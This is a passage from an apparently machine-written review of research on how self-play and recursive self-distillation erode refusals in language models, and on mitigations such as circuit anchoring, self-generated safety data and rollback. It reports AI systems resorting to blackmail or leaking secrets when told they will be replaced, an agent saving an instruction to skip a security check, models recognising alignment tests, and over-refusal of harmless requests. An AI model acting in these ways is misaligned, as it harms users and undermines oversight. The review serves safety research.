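| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 66.5% to 60.8% | 55.3% to 45.0% | 73.4% to 67.7% | 32.5% to 5.0% |

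Every score fell. A drop of 4.5 points on HarmBench could be chance, since it has 400 requests, but chance can't explain drops of 6 to 9 points on SALAD-Bench, which has more than 21,000. The largest change was on RedCode-Gen, where the smaller coding model refused 50 of 160 requests before training and one afterwards. This test counts any code as a failure to refuse, even if the code has nothing to do with the request. Absolute Zero trains only on coding tasks, so the model may have learned to answer every request for code with code.

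Absolute Zero also starts from base models, which haven't had the instruction tuning in which developers usually teach refusals. Some of their early safe answers may have been too poor to be harmful, in which case the models would score as less safe as they became more capable. But Shao and colleagues found that a chat model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, also became less safe after training on planning tasks that language models had generated.

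To see how the loss of safety develops, the researchers repeated Absolute Zero training on the two 7B models for 200 steps and ran HarmBench every ten steps. The safe rate drifted downward throughout, so they conclude that the damage is cumulative. Their results are shown as a smoothed curve. Each measurement on 400 requests has a standard error of more than two percentage points, so the overall trend is more reliable than any single dip.

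SEAgent is a program that operates a computer and trains on tasks of increasing difficulty that it sets itself. After this training, the share of 140 risky tasks that it completed unsafely rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. Part of this increase may reflect greater skill, because the trained agent completes far more tasks of every kind. Its success rate in a word processor, for example, rose from 4.4% to 31.8%. But skill doesn't explain the whole increase, because the original agent refused some harmful instructions outright and avoided phishing websites, and the trained agent did neither.

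### Three chat models over 500 steps

Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, started with small chat models that refused almost all of the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench test. They trained each model for 500 steps in two loops, Absolute Zero and EVOL-RL. EVOL-RL trains on mathematics without labels and rewards majority answers and novelty. The table shows refusal rates for EVOL-RL.

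| Model | Before training | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 99.0% | 69.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 98.7% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 96.2% | 72.1% |

Absolute Zero produced similar curves. In both loops, the models lost 15 to 20 points within the first 200 steps and then declined more slowly, ending at roughly 70% to 75%. In a much longer run of 5,000 steps, the Gemma model ended at 61.2%.

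This is better evidence of a loss than the Absolute Zero results for raw models, because the high starting rates leave little doubt that these models had learned to refuse. The exact figures are less certain, because the paper gives 69.85% for both Qwen3-4B and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and one of the two may be a copying error.

Liu and colleagues point out that a model with a 70% refusal rate will comply with nearly a third of harmful requests. That is an upper limit, since a model can fail to refuse and still give a useless answer. Shao and colleagues saw a similar gap between refusals lost and attacks that succeeded in a coding agent that stored lessons from earlier tasks in its prompt. After three rounds, its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen had fallen from 99.4% to 54.4%, but the share of successful attacks had risen by only 20 points. The model's weights did not change, so refusal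 rates can fall without any training.

Because the pattern is consistent, Liu and colleagues conclude that losing refusals is an inherent risk of unconstrained self-evolution. But they didn't train the same models on ordinary mathematics or code for the same number of steps, so the experiment can't rule out that any further training on such tasks would cause the loss.

### Self-distillation with harmless cues

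The largest losses come from a different kind of loop. In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. In self-distillation, the same model plays both parts. The teacher sees a prompt *x* and some extra text *f*, the student sees only *x*, and training brings the student's predictions closer to the teacher's. When the teacher writes the answer, the loss is

Σ *D*(*P*(· | *x*, *f*, earlier tokens) ‖ *P*(· | *x*, earlier tokens)),

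where *D* is the KL divergence between the two predictions of the next token, summed over the answer. The student thus learns to respond as if it had read the extra text. G-Zero's hints work on a similar principle. The process is recursive if the updated student becomes the next teacher.

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, ran this loop on Qwen3 14B and Microsoft's Phi-4 14B. The training prompts were 20 harmful requests, all of which both models initially refused or answered safely. The extra text was a short cue that stayed the same throughout each run. Two of the cues, "Excellent" and "I like Owls", were unrelated to the requests. A third, "Do not help with my request", served as a control, because learning to behave as if it were present should make a model refuse more.

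The test of compliance, the opposite of refusal, was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests that didn't overlap with the training prompts. With "Excellent", compliance rose from 31% to 97% in Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% in Phi-4. With the owl cue, it reached 89% in Phi-4. The increases were smaller when the student wrote the answers and the teacher only supplied the target probabilities, with "Excellent" leading to compliance of 47% to 57%. With the control cue, compliance fell or stayed close to its starting level.

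Scores on grade-school mathematics and instruction-following did not decline, so a developer who ran only those benchmarks would have concluded that training had done no harm.

The reported figures are peaks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the model after every pass through the prompts, discarded versions with more than 5% broken output, and selected the one with the highest combined harm score on a separate set of questions. With longer training, the models eventually produced nonsense, such as echoes of the cue. Choosing the most harmful version exaggerates how much a developer would lose by stopping at an arbitrary point, but it can't explain the difference from the control cue, because they chose versions the same way for both.

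They also replaced the fixed cue with messages from a simulated user, played by a smaller Qwen model with instructions to accept refusals. In one version, the user asked for clear and useful explanations before Qwen3 answered, and compliance rose to as much as 64%. That request may have favoured explaining over refusing. In the other version, the user praised each answer after Qwen3 had written it. At first this meant praising refusals, yet compliance still rose to as much as 55%. Once unsafe answers appeared, however, the user praised those too.

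### Harmless prompts and larger models

Harmful requests in the training set made the effect much easier to produce. In the next experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced some of the 20 harmful requests with random harmless questions, such as how many days a leap year has. The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench after training with "Excellent". Each result comes from one training run.

| Harmful requests among the 20 prompts | Qwen3, teacher's answers | Qwen3, student's answers | Phi-4, teacher's answers | Phi-4, student's answers |
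|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31% | 31% | 26% | 26% |
| 15 | 88% | 49% | 99% | 79% |
| 10 | 84% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| 5 | 72% | 14% | 90% | 75% |

Five harmful requests were enough to raise compliance substantially in three of the four cases. Compliance did not rise when all the prompts were random and harmless, although Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe this finding only as preliminary exploration. The finding matters for self-play because the tasks there are usually harmless mathematics or code.

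Harmless prompts could still weaken refusals when the researchers selected them using a method that predicts this effect. They found sets of such prompts that raised compliance to between 53% and 83%. The answers after this training were often not very harmful, with averages no higher than 0.24 on StrongREJECT, a test that scores harmfulness from 0 to 1.

A reverse version of the method, intended as a safeguard, trained the models on the 20 harmless prompts with the lowest predicted risk. This slightly lowered Qwen3's compliance but raised Phi-4's from 26% to 55% with the teacher's answers and to 47% with the student's. Since the prompts that looked safest could double compliance, it is surprising that random ones had no effect. The preliminary result may not hold for every model or length of training.

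The effect also varied with model size. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the experiment with "Excellent" and harmful prompts on six Qwen3 models, compliance fell slightly in the smallest (0.6B parameters) and rose by 64 points in the largest (32B). They suggest that larger models respond more strongly to text in the prompt, which gives the student more to learn from the cue. The 14B model's increase on SORRY-Bench was about as large as the 32B model's, probably because compliance was already close to 100%.

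### Why the first few words matter

A refusal is usually recognizable from its opening words. An answer that begins with "I'm sorry, but" most naturally continues as a refusal, and one that begins with "Here are the steps" as compliance. In earlier work, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues argued that safety training is often shallow because it mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens. A small change to those probabilities can therefore switch the whole answer between refusal and compliance, even if the rest of the model is almost the same.

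Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a matching pattern when they measured the KL divergence between the original and retrained models at each position in the answer. The divergence grew with every pass through the prompts, and most of it was in the first few tokens. They suggest that the cue slightly shifts the probabilities of those tokens and that recursion amplifies the shift.

To see how this could happen, suppose a model starts 97% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal. Suppose also that the cue multiplies the odds of opening without a refusal by 1.5, and that the student copies the teacher perfectly in each round.

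| Rounds | Original model remains the teacher | Updated student becomes the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3% | 3% |
| 1 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| 5 | 4.4% | 19% |
| 10 | 4.4% | 64% |
| 15 | 4.4% | 93% |

The student absorbs the cue's effect once when the teacher is fixed, but with a recursive teacher, the cue acts again on a model that has already absorbed it. Resetting the reference model after every round of reward optimization has a similar effect. The same explanation fits the control cue, which shifts probability toward refusals that repetition then strengthens.

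This explanation is incomplete, though. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues added "Excellent" or "I like Owls" to the original models' prompts, compliance stayed about the same or fell. If recursion only amplified the cue's initial effect on compliance, refusals should have stayed the same or strengthened. The cue's effect must therefore change as the weights change, or start with a shift in wording that compliance rates don't measure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues present their explanation as a hypothesis and leave open which cues cause the problem.

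### A check protects only what it scores

Python checks Absolute Zero's coding tasks, so a missing check on those tasks cannot explain its loss of refusals. In Liu and colleagues' models, refusals fell by similar amounts whether the reward came from Python or from majority votes, so an external check on the answers seems to have little effect on refusals.

Neither loop includes a check on how the model responds to harmful requests. If an update improves a coding answer and also makes refusals less likely, the reward reflects only the improvement. Go programs don't have this problem, because their designers want them only to win, and the rules fully determine who won. A chat model has many behaviours that its developers want to keep, and a coding reward measures almost none of them.

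The reward may even work against refusals directly. A model that declines a coding task gets no reward, so training favours attempting every task. Shao and colleagues similarly suggest that repeated feedback strengthens a model's existing tendency to pursue the goal and please the user, until the model neglects safety. Nobody has tested whether the habit of attempting every task carries over from harmless coding tasks to harmful requests.

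*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that when harmful requests enter a majority-vote loop, training strengthens whichever response the model already gives most often, whether refusal or compliance.

### Does ordinary fine-tuning explain the loss?

A model can lose refusals without repeated self-training. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a chat model on harmless instructions can weaken its refusals, even if the developer doesn't intend it. Any self-play loop also fine-tunes the model on a narrow set of tasks, so that fine-tuning alone could weaken refusals too.

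*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a useful comparison with self-play, because none of the models it covers wrote its own tasks. The researchers gave models harmful prompts from five datasets before and after training for mathematics or code. The share of harmful answers rose by about 25 percentage points on average for two models that other developers had fine-tuned on fixed mathematics examples, but fell by about three points for models trained by reinforcement learning with an external check.

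This suggests that checked reinforcement learning is fairly gentle on refusals when the tasks come from people. But the average hides a difference between types of model. On the largest dataset, with 1,000 prompts, harmful answers became less common in a raw mathematics model that had given them 63% of the time. In the chat models, which had refusals to lose, they became somewhat more common:

| Starting model | Training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
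|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning, OpenThinker | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Fine-tuning, s1.1 | 9.9% | 50.3% |

Cho and colleagues also derive a limit on how much safety can change at the optimum of reward minus a KL penalty. For a given prompt, let *g* be the chance that a way of answering is correct, *s* the chance that it is safe, and *w* = exp(*g*/*β*). The change in safety is then at most

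|Cov(*s*, *w*)| / E[*w*],

with both quantities calculated under the original model. If correctness and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. A harmful request earns no mathematics reward however the model answers it, so the formula predicts no change there either.

This argument's weakness is that it treats each prompt separately, although the model uses the same weights to answer all of them. The formula therefore leaves out any effect that training on mathematics has on refusals, which is the concern with benign fine-tuning.

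Liu and colleagues' models appear to have lost more of their refusals than Cho and colleagues' reinforcement-learning models, which might mean that self-made tasks or recursion add to the damage. But the two studies used different models, tests and training lengths, and Cho and colleagues stopped their training early. A fair comparison would train three copies of one model for the same number of steps: one on tasks from people, one on stored tasks from the original model, and one on new tasks that the copy generates as it trains. If only the last copy lost its refusals, recursion would be the likely cause.

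Shao and colleagues inspected the tasks and solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's self-play and found nothing harmful in them. They then fine-tuned the original model on all the correct solutions, without the self-play loop. The original model's safe rate on HarmBench was 70.5%. It fell to 63.5% after self-play and to 52.25% after fine-tuning on the solutions, so the loop is not necessary for the loss.

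Shao and colleagues conclude that optimization pressure may be a primary cause, though they call the experiment preliminary. The result agrees with Cho and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on fixed examples harms refusals more than reinforcement learning does. The experiment doesn't rule out a contribution from recursion, because the solutions came from successive versions of the model. Fine-tuning on a similar number of human-written solutions would have shown whether the source of the solutions mattered.

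Abdel Sadek and colleagues isolated recursion more directly. When they fine-tuned the original models on the original teacher's answers to the 20 harmful requests, compliance fell slightly. When they ran self-distillation with the teacher frozen, compliance again did not rise. The recursive loop both updated the teacher and generated new answers on every pass, while the frozen teacher's 20 answers stayed the same, so the comparison changed two things. But a frozen teacher that refuses these requests would probably have refused them in new answers too. Recursion was therefore very likely necessary for the loss of refusals in this experiment.

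The two sets of results are compatible because the training data differed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' comparison models trained on refusals, which should preserve refusing, while Shao and colleagues' model trained on code that contained no refusals. For self-play on code or mathematics, the evidence better supports ordinary fine-tuning than recursion as the cause of lost refusals. The timing also fits fine-tuning better, because Liu and colleagues' models lost refusals fastest at the beginning. When recursion amplifies a small shift, as in the example with opening words, the loss starts slowly and then accelerates.

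### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Shao and colleagues inspected the data for harmful content, but this may not be enough to rule out the data as a cause. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes an effect called subliminal learning. A teacher model with some trait, such as a preference for owls, writes sequences of numbers. A student model trained on these numbers acquires the trait, even if the researchers have removed every reference to it. A teacher that misbehaves broadly can pass on its misbehaviour in the same way.

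The effect requires a teacher and student built on the same base model, or on base models that behave alike. A short calculation shows why shared weights matter. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small shift *u*. On any input, their outputs then differ by approximately *Ju*, where the matrix *J* describes how the outputs change with the weights. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by *ηJ*ᵀ*Ju*, where *η* sets the size of the step. The part of this movement in the direction of *u* is proportional to

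*u*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Ju* = ‖*Ju*‖²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input, including a list of numbers, therefore moves the student toward the teacher's weights or leaves it where it is in that direction. If the two models had unrelated weights, *Ju* would no longer describe the difference between their outputs. The calculation covers one small step with direct access to the teacher's outputs, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular trait will pass through a finite sample of text.

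It is unclear how much this matters in practice. According to Nature Asia, the researchers acknowledge that they tested simple traits, such as favourite animals, and that the mechanism needs further study. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. It mainly studies open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. If the explanation is right, subliminal learning may be rare when developers train all of a model's weights, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did.

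Subliminal learning also differs from the observed effect because it requires a teacher that already has the trait. In the experiment, the first teacher refused the training requests, and the unsafe behaviour appeared only as the self-training loop continued.

In self-play, successive generations come from the same base model, so they meet the condition for subliminal learning. But many loops can pass on a loss of refusals without it, because each round continues from the previous round's weights and inherits any changes. The training data matters more when each round restarts from the original model, as in Propose, Solve, Verify. A proof checker can confirm that every program meets its specification, but it can't detect whether the programs also carry a trait of the model that wrote them.

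Shao and colleagues' fine-tuned model started from the original weights and learned from solutions by later versions that had become less safe, so it may have copied some of their behaviour. But it ended up less safe than the final self-play model, so copying can't explain the whole drop in safety. The effect of copying could be measured by fine-tuning two copies of the original model on equal amounts of correct code, one on solutions from the original model and the other on solutions from a version that refuses less. If the second copy lost more refusals, the difference would have to come from the solutions, even though none of them contains anything harmful.

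## Ways to keep refusals intact during self-training

Self-play on mathematics or code can weaken refusals because the reward doesn't measure them. A developer can freeze the parts of the network that produce refusals, also train the model to refuse harmful requests, or test each version's refusals before using it to train the next. Researchers have tried each approach, but rarely over many generations of a model's weights.

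### Anchoring the features behind refusals

Liu and colleagues, whose chat models lost about a quarter of their refusals in 500 steps, propose a method called circuit-anchored evolution. It uses transcoders, auxiliary networks that translate a layer's activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. To find the features that matter for refusing, they give each one the score

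*α* = *f* × ∂ log *P*(refusal) / ∂*f*,

where *f* is the feature's activation. The derivative shows how much a small increase in the feature raises the log-probability of a refusal, and multiplying by *f* estimates the feature's current contribution. Liu and colleagues computed these scores on 1,429 harmful prompts from three collections and kept the features that scored highly in all three. These "safety circuits" contain 1.2% to 1.8% of all features.

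Self-play training then penalizes drift from those features' original activations on 64 reference prompts. This leaves about 98% of the features free to change, whereas an ordinary KL penalty restrains the model's whole output.

Setting the chosen features to zero in the Llama model reduced refusals on AdvBench from 96.2% to 48.7%, while changing an equal number of random features had no consistent effect. The chosen features therefore contribute to refusals, but about half of the refusals remained without them, so other parts of the network must contribute too.

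With the penalty, all three small chat models kept refusal rates above 95% for 500 steps, in both Absolute Zero and EVOL-RL. Liu and colleagues also ran two harder tests:

| Model and length | Refusals, no anchor | Refusals, anchored | Capability, no anchor | Capability, anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, 500 steps | 69.9% | 98.5% | 64.7 | 64.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 5,000 steps | 61.2% | 95.8% | 45.8 | 45.4 |

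The second row is the better evidence, because the 69.9% in the first is the figure that may be a copying error.

The study also compared anchoring with a safety reward, in which an outside model penalizes unsafe outputs during self-play. The reward slowed the loss of refusals but reduced the gains in capability, and anchoring did better on both. The comparison may have favored anchoring, because if the reward model scored only the loop's own mathematics and coding answers, it would rarely have scored a response to a harmful request.

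The main drawback of anchoring is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Liu and colleagues report an over-refusal rate below 18% on 1,000 ordinary instructions with a penalty weight of 0.8, so the model could still decline about one harmless request in six. Elsewhere they give the weight as 0.1, but in their comparison of weights on the Llama model, refusals reached only about 90% at 0.5, so the results above 95% probably required the stronger penalty and its higher over-refusal.

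### What the anchoring theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that if the anchor loss, the measured movement of the chosen features, is at most *ε*, then the average probability of refusing a harmful prompt changes by at most

*C*√*ε*,

where *C* depends on the number of features, the size of their activations and how sensitive refusals are to them. If *C* were 10, an anchor loss of 0.0001 would limit the change to 10 percentage points, and a loss of 0.01 would guarantee nothing.

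The theorem doesn't show that the loss stays small, because the penalty only discourages movement and a large enough task reward can outweigh it. The proof also treats the probability of refusing as depending only on the anchored features. Liu and colleagues say they verify this link by experiment instead of assuming it, but half of the Llama model's refusals survived when those features were zero. Training could weaken that half without changing the anchored features.

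Another concern is that the features are identified only once, before self-play begins. *SafeEvo* (2026) tracked refusal circuits during safety training and found that they were unstable and more than one circuit could account for refusals. Safety training deliberately changes refusals, so the circuits may change less during self-play on mathematics. The 5,000-step run suggests that a fixed anchor can last in one small model. A developer would still need to measure refusals directly, because a low anchor loss doesn't guarantee that the model still refuses.

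### Refusals that the model writes itself

Shao and colleagues tried to restore safety after self-play by using DPO to train an Absolute Zero model on 1,000 pairs of answers from an outside safety dataset. The model's safe rate on HarmBench rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, compared with 64.0% before self-play. The gain is 13 of 400 answers, which could be chance. The repair also depends on human supervision and would presumably have to be repeated if self-play continued.

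Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, had the model write its own safety data. They worked with reasoning models that often comply with harmful requests, on the theory that such models can still recognize harm when told to look for it. The procedure has three steps:

1. A frozen copy of the model receives each harmful request after an instruction that calls it harmful and tells the model to refuse. It answers harmless requests without the instruction.
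2. Llama-Guard-3, an outside safety classifier, removes any answer it considers unsafe.
3. The model trains on the remaining requests and answers, without the instruction.

This method is self-distillation with a cue, the same process that destroyed refusals in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, but here the cue is an instruction to refuse and the process runs only once.

Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 35.1% to 9.1%, and its average reasoning score rose from 76.1% to 78.4%. The model refused 1.2% of harmless requests that look risky, up from 0.4%. The gains were smaller in some other models. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 still gave harmful answers 53.0% of the time, down from 67.3%.

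There is a mathematical reason to prefer the model's own answers. Suppose it answers a request safely with probability *α*. For any distribution *r* that contains only safe answers,

*D*(*r*‖original) = log(1/*α*) + *D*(*r*‖original with unsafe answers removed).

The second term is zero only if *r* keeps the model's safe answers in their original proportions. If the model answers safely a quarter of the time, the smallest possible change is therefore 2 bits, and training on another model's refusals will usually require more. The instruction to refuse also shifts the proportions somewhat, so ThinkSafe doesn't reach the minimum. Still, borrowed data can weaken reasoning considerably. Qwen3-1.7B's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points after training on safety data from a DeepSeek model of similar size.

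The table compares methods on Qwen3-0.6B. The safety score averages the rates of harmful answers on three tests and the over-refusal rate, so lower is better.

| Method | Safety score | Reasoning | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 48.2 | 45.0 | – |
| GRPO, with a safety classifier in the reward | 37.0 | 45.7 | 21.3 |
| Self-distillation on the student's own answers, fixed teacher | 28.9 | 45.7 | 37.2 |
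| ThinkSafe | 29.7 | 44.0 | 3.05 |
| ThinkSafe with a KL penalty on harmless requests | 26.4 | 45.5 | 3.45 |

Lee and colleagues also tried filtering without the instruction. Qwen3-8B's safety score (lower is safer) rose slightly from 19.6 before training to 21.3, while ThinkSafe reduced it to 4.5. But the filter-only version kept a request only if all five sampled answers were safe. A request that the model handles safely half the time passes this filter 3% of the time, and one that it handles safely 95% of the time passes 77% of the time. The filter removed most of the requests the model could learn from, so the missing instruction may not explain the whole difference.

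Llama-Guard-3 both filtered ThinkSafe's training data and scored the three harm tests. If it misclassifies some kind of harmful answer as safe, ThinkSafe can train the model to give such answers, and the tests will miss them. Lee and colleagues leave repeated rounds to future work, and they note that the method may not work on base models, because those have had no safety training for it to use.

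*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) adds harmful requests to the self-play loop. One model writes attacks, defends against them, and revisits attacks that succeeded before. Attacks succeeded significantly less often, though training took more compute than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Dilemmas from a written specification

Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, provide the strongest evidence that self-training can improve safety. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a short list of subjects and threats and a written specification of how it should behave, with chapters on safety, ethics and helpfulness, and the model did almost everything else.

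The model first wrote 935 scenarios and developed them into 7,137 pairs of dilemmas. The two dilemmas in a pair differ in one important fact, such as whether the person asking has authorization, so the right response changes. For each dilemma, the model also wrote a checklist for grading answers and checked that it agreed with the specification. To remove trivial dilemmas, the model then checked that at least one of its own trial answers in each pair failed.

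Zhang and colleagues trained the model in two ways. In the fine-tuning version, it answered each dilemma 16 times with the specification in its prompt. It then trained on the best answer, without the specification, as long as that answer satisfied every section. In the reinforcement-learning version, the reward was

*R* = (share of checklist items passed) × (share of specification sections satisfied).

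If the model judges that its own answer passes three of four checklist items and satisfies seven of eight sections, the answer scores 0.75 × 0.875, or about 0.66.

They tested the results mainly on tasks where a model uses tools, although all the training dilemmas were single questions. AgentHarm measures how far a model carries out harmful tasks. Agentic Misalignment measures how often an email assistant that has been told it is about to be replaced resorts to blackmail, leaks secrets or lets someone die.

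| Test | Before | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks (lower is better) | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| AgentHarm, harmless tasks (higher is better) | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 |
| Agentic Misalignment (lower is better) | 79.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| Harmless requests refused | 1.2% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 85.2% | 82.0% | 84.2% |

These results show that self-training doesn't have to erode safety. They are consistent with the losses in mathematics and code, because SIGMA rewards the behaviour that those loops don't measure. Zhang and colleagues didn't combine SIGMA with self-play on other tasks, so it's unknown whether the gains would survive such training.

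The improvement on Agentic Misalignment also depends partly on reasoning before acting. With reasoning switched off, the fine-tuned model's rate was 38.4%, compared with 84.0% for the original. Zhang and colleagues add that models may recognize alignment tests, which would make good scores harder to interpret.

### How much the specification contributes

SIGMA has no outside grader, but the specification gives it outside information about what the developer wants, and the results depended on what the specification contained. A specification with only the safety chapters reduced misalignment the most, but the score on harmless AgentHarm tasks fell to 66.8. A specification with only the helpfulness chapter did not make the model less harmful on AgentHarm. Section titles alone worked less well than the full text.

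A simpler method used the same specification without SIGMA's dilemmas or checklists. The model answered plain prompts with the specification in view, then trained on those answers. This reduced Agentic Misalignment from 79.1 to 11.6, about 90% of SIGMA's improvement on that test.

Training cannot change the specification, but the model still has to interpret it, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method amplifies the model's own interpretation. Grading against the specification alone raised the AgentHarm score to 26.7, worse than before training. Checklists alone lowered the score to 16.1 but barely improved results on Agentic Misalignment. Self-grading worked best in this experiment when it combined the specification's general principles with a checklist of specific questions about each answer.

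Zhang and colleagues ran only one round. They describe the judge as the original Qwen model, so it apparently stayed fixed during training. In a second round, the trained model would write and grade the new dilemmas. If the judge also changed during training, it could drift toward approving everything, as in Dash and colleagues' experiments with a shared writer and judge.

Frontier developers have also published methods that train safety directly, as SIGMA does, instead of protecting it during self-play on other tasks. SIGMA's specification is partly adapted from Claude's Constitution, which Anthropic released in January 2026. In Anthropic's earlier Constitutional AI, a model critiques and revises its own answers using written principles, and OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment trains models to reason about a safety specification. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude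 why* (May 2026) found that training on curated conversations with users seeking ethical advice also reduced Agentic Misalignment.

### Testing each version against the original

Developers can also measure the refusal rate after every round and stop training when it falls. Comparing each version only with the previous one can miss a slow decline. Suppose the refusal rate starts at 99% and falls by one percentage point per round. An alarm set to go off at a three-point drop from the previous round would not go off even after 20 rounds, but it would go off in the third round if it measured the drop from the original model.

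Tests also need enough requests to detect small drops in the refusal rate. If chance affects each test independently, detecting a drop from 99% to 98% at two standard errors takes about 1,200 requests, more than twice the size of AdvBench. Detecting a drop from 60% to 59% takes about 19,000.

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, compare each new answer with the starting model's answer. Their Goal Drift Index is

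The weighted sum gives the change in meaning a weight of 0.38, the change in the distribution of answers 0.29, the change in format 0.21, and the change in vocabulary 0.12.

The process stops if the index exceeds a threshold or if the answers break essential rules. Sahoo and colleagues used a threshold of 0.44 and had Qwen3-8B revise its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles. The average index was between 0.32 and 0.35, depending on the subject, and scores improved by 18% on code and 4% on truthfulness.

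The experiment provides little evidence about refusals during self-training. The model revised its answers through prompts, so its weights never changed, and none of the three benchmarks tests refusals. The experiment had no comparison run without monitoring, so it's unclear whether the safeguards prevented anything. The paper also gives contradictory figures for the share of tasks that converged, 27.5% and 91.5%. Even in a real training loop, an index computed on coding answers would not detect that the model had stopped refusing harmful requests.

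### Rolling back to a safe version

A failed test helps only if the developer stops using the version that failed. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with language models that repeatedly edited small programs to make them use fewer resources. The programs had to check permissions before acting. The language models' weights stayed fixed, and the tests measured unauthorized actions instead of refusals.

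In one example, a program saves time by storing a record that a user has permission. It passes every test until the service adds a new way to withdraw permission, which the program doesn't detect. All 24 programs edited by GPT-5.6 Sol passed the earlier tests, but 22 became unsafe after a change of this kind.

The researchers then compared ways to choose which program to run. When the system relied on old test scores, it kept an unsafe program in 22 of 48 runs, even though a correct one was available every time. When it retested the stored programs, none of the 48 choices failed the updated tests, but six were unsafe in separate tests that combined events in new ways. A model version that passes a fixed set of refusal tests could likewise fail on kinds of requests the set leaves out.

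Rejecting bad updates wasn't enough either. In 14 cases, the current program and both proposed replacements failed, so keeping the current program left an unsafe one running. Returning to the original program restored safety in all 14 cases.

The starting point for repairs also mattered. Zhang and colleagues had language models try to fix 42 failed programs over six generations. At the end, 14 programs were still unsafe when the models edited the failed version, compared with one when they edited the original. Self-training involves a similar choice between resuming from the latest weights and resuming from the original ones, but nobody has compared the two for refusals.

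Later training on clean tasks may not remove an inherited problem. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe an experiment in which contaminated tasks led a self-improving agent to save an instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code, even after further improvement on clean tasks. Restoring a version from before the contamination would remove the instruction.

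In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, fully testing every update, or rolling back to a version that passed the current tests, produced correct programs after 12 generations. These programs cost over 43% less to run than the originals, excluding the cost of testing. Refusals are harder to test this way because a judge has to decide whether an answer is harmful, while a program's log shows exactly whether it acted without permission.
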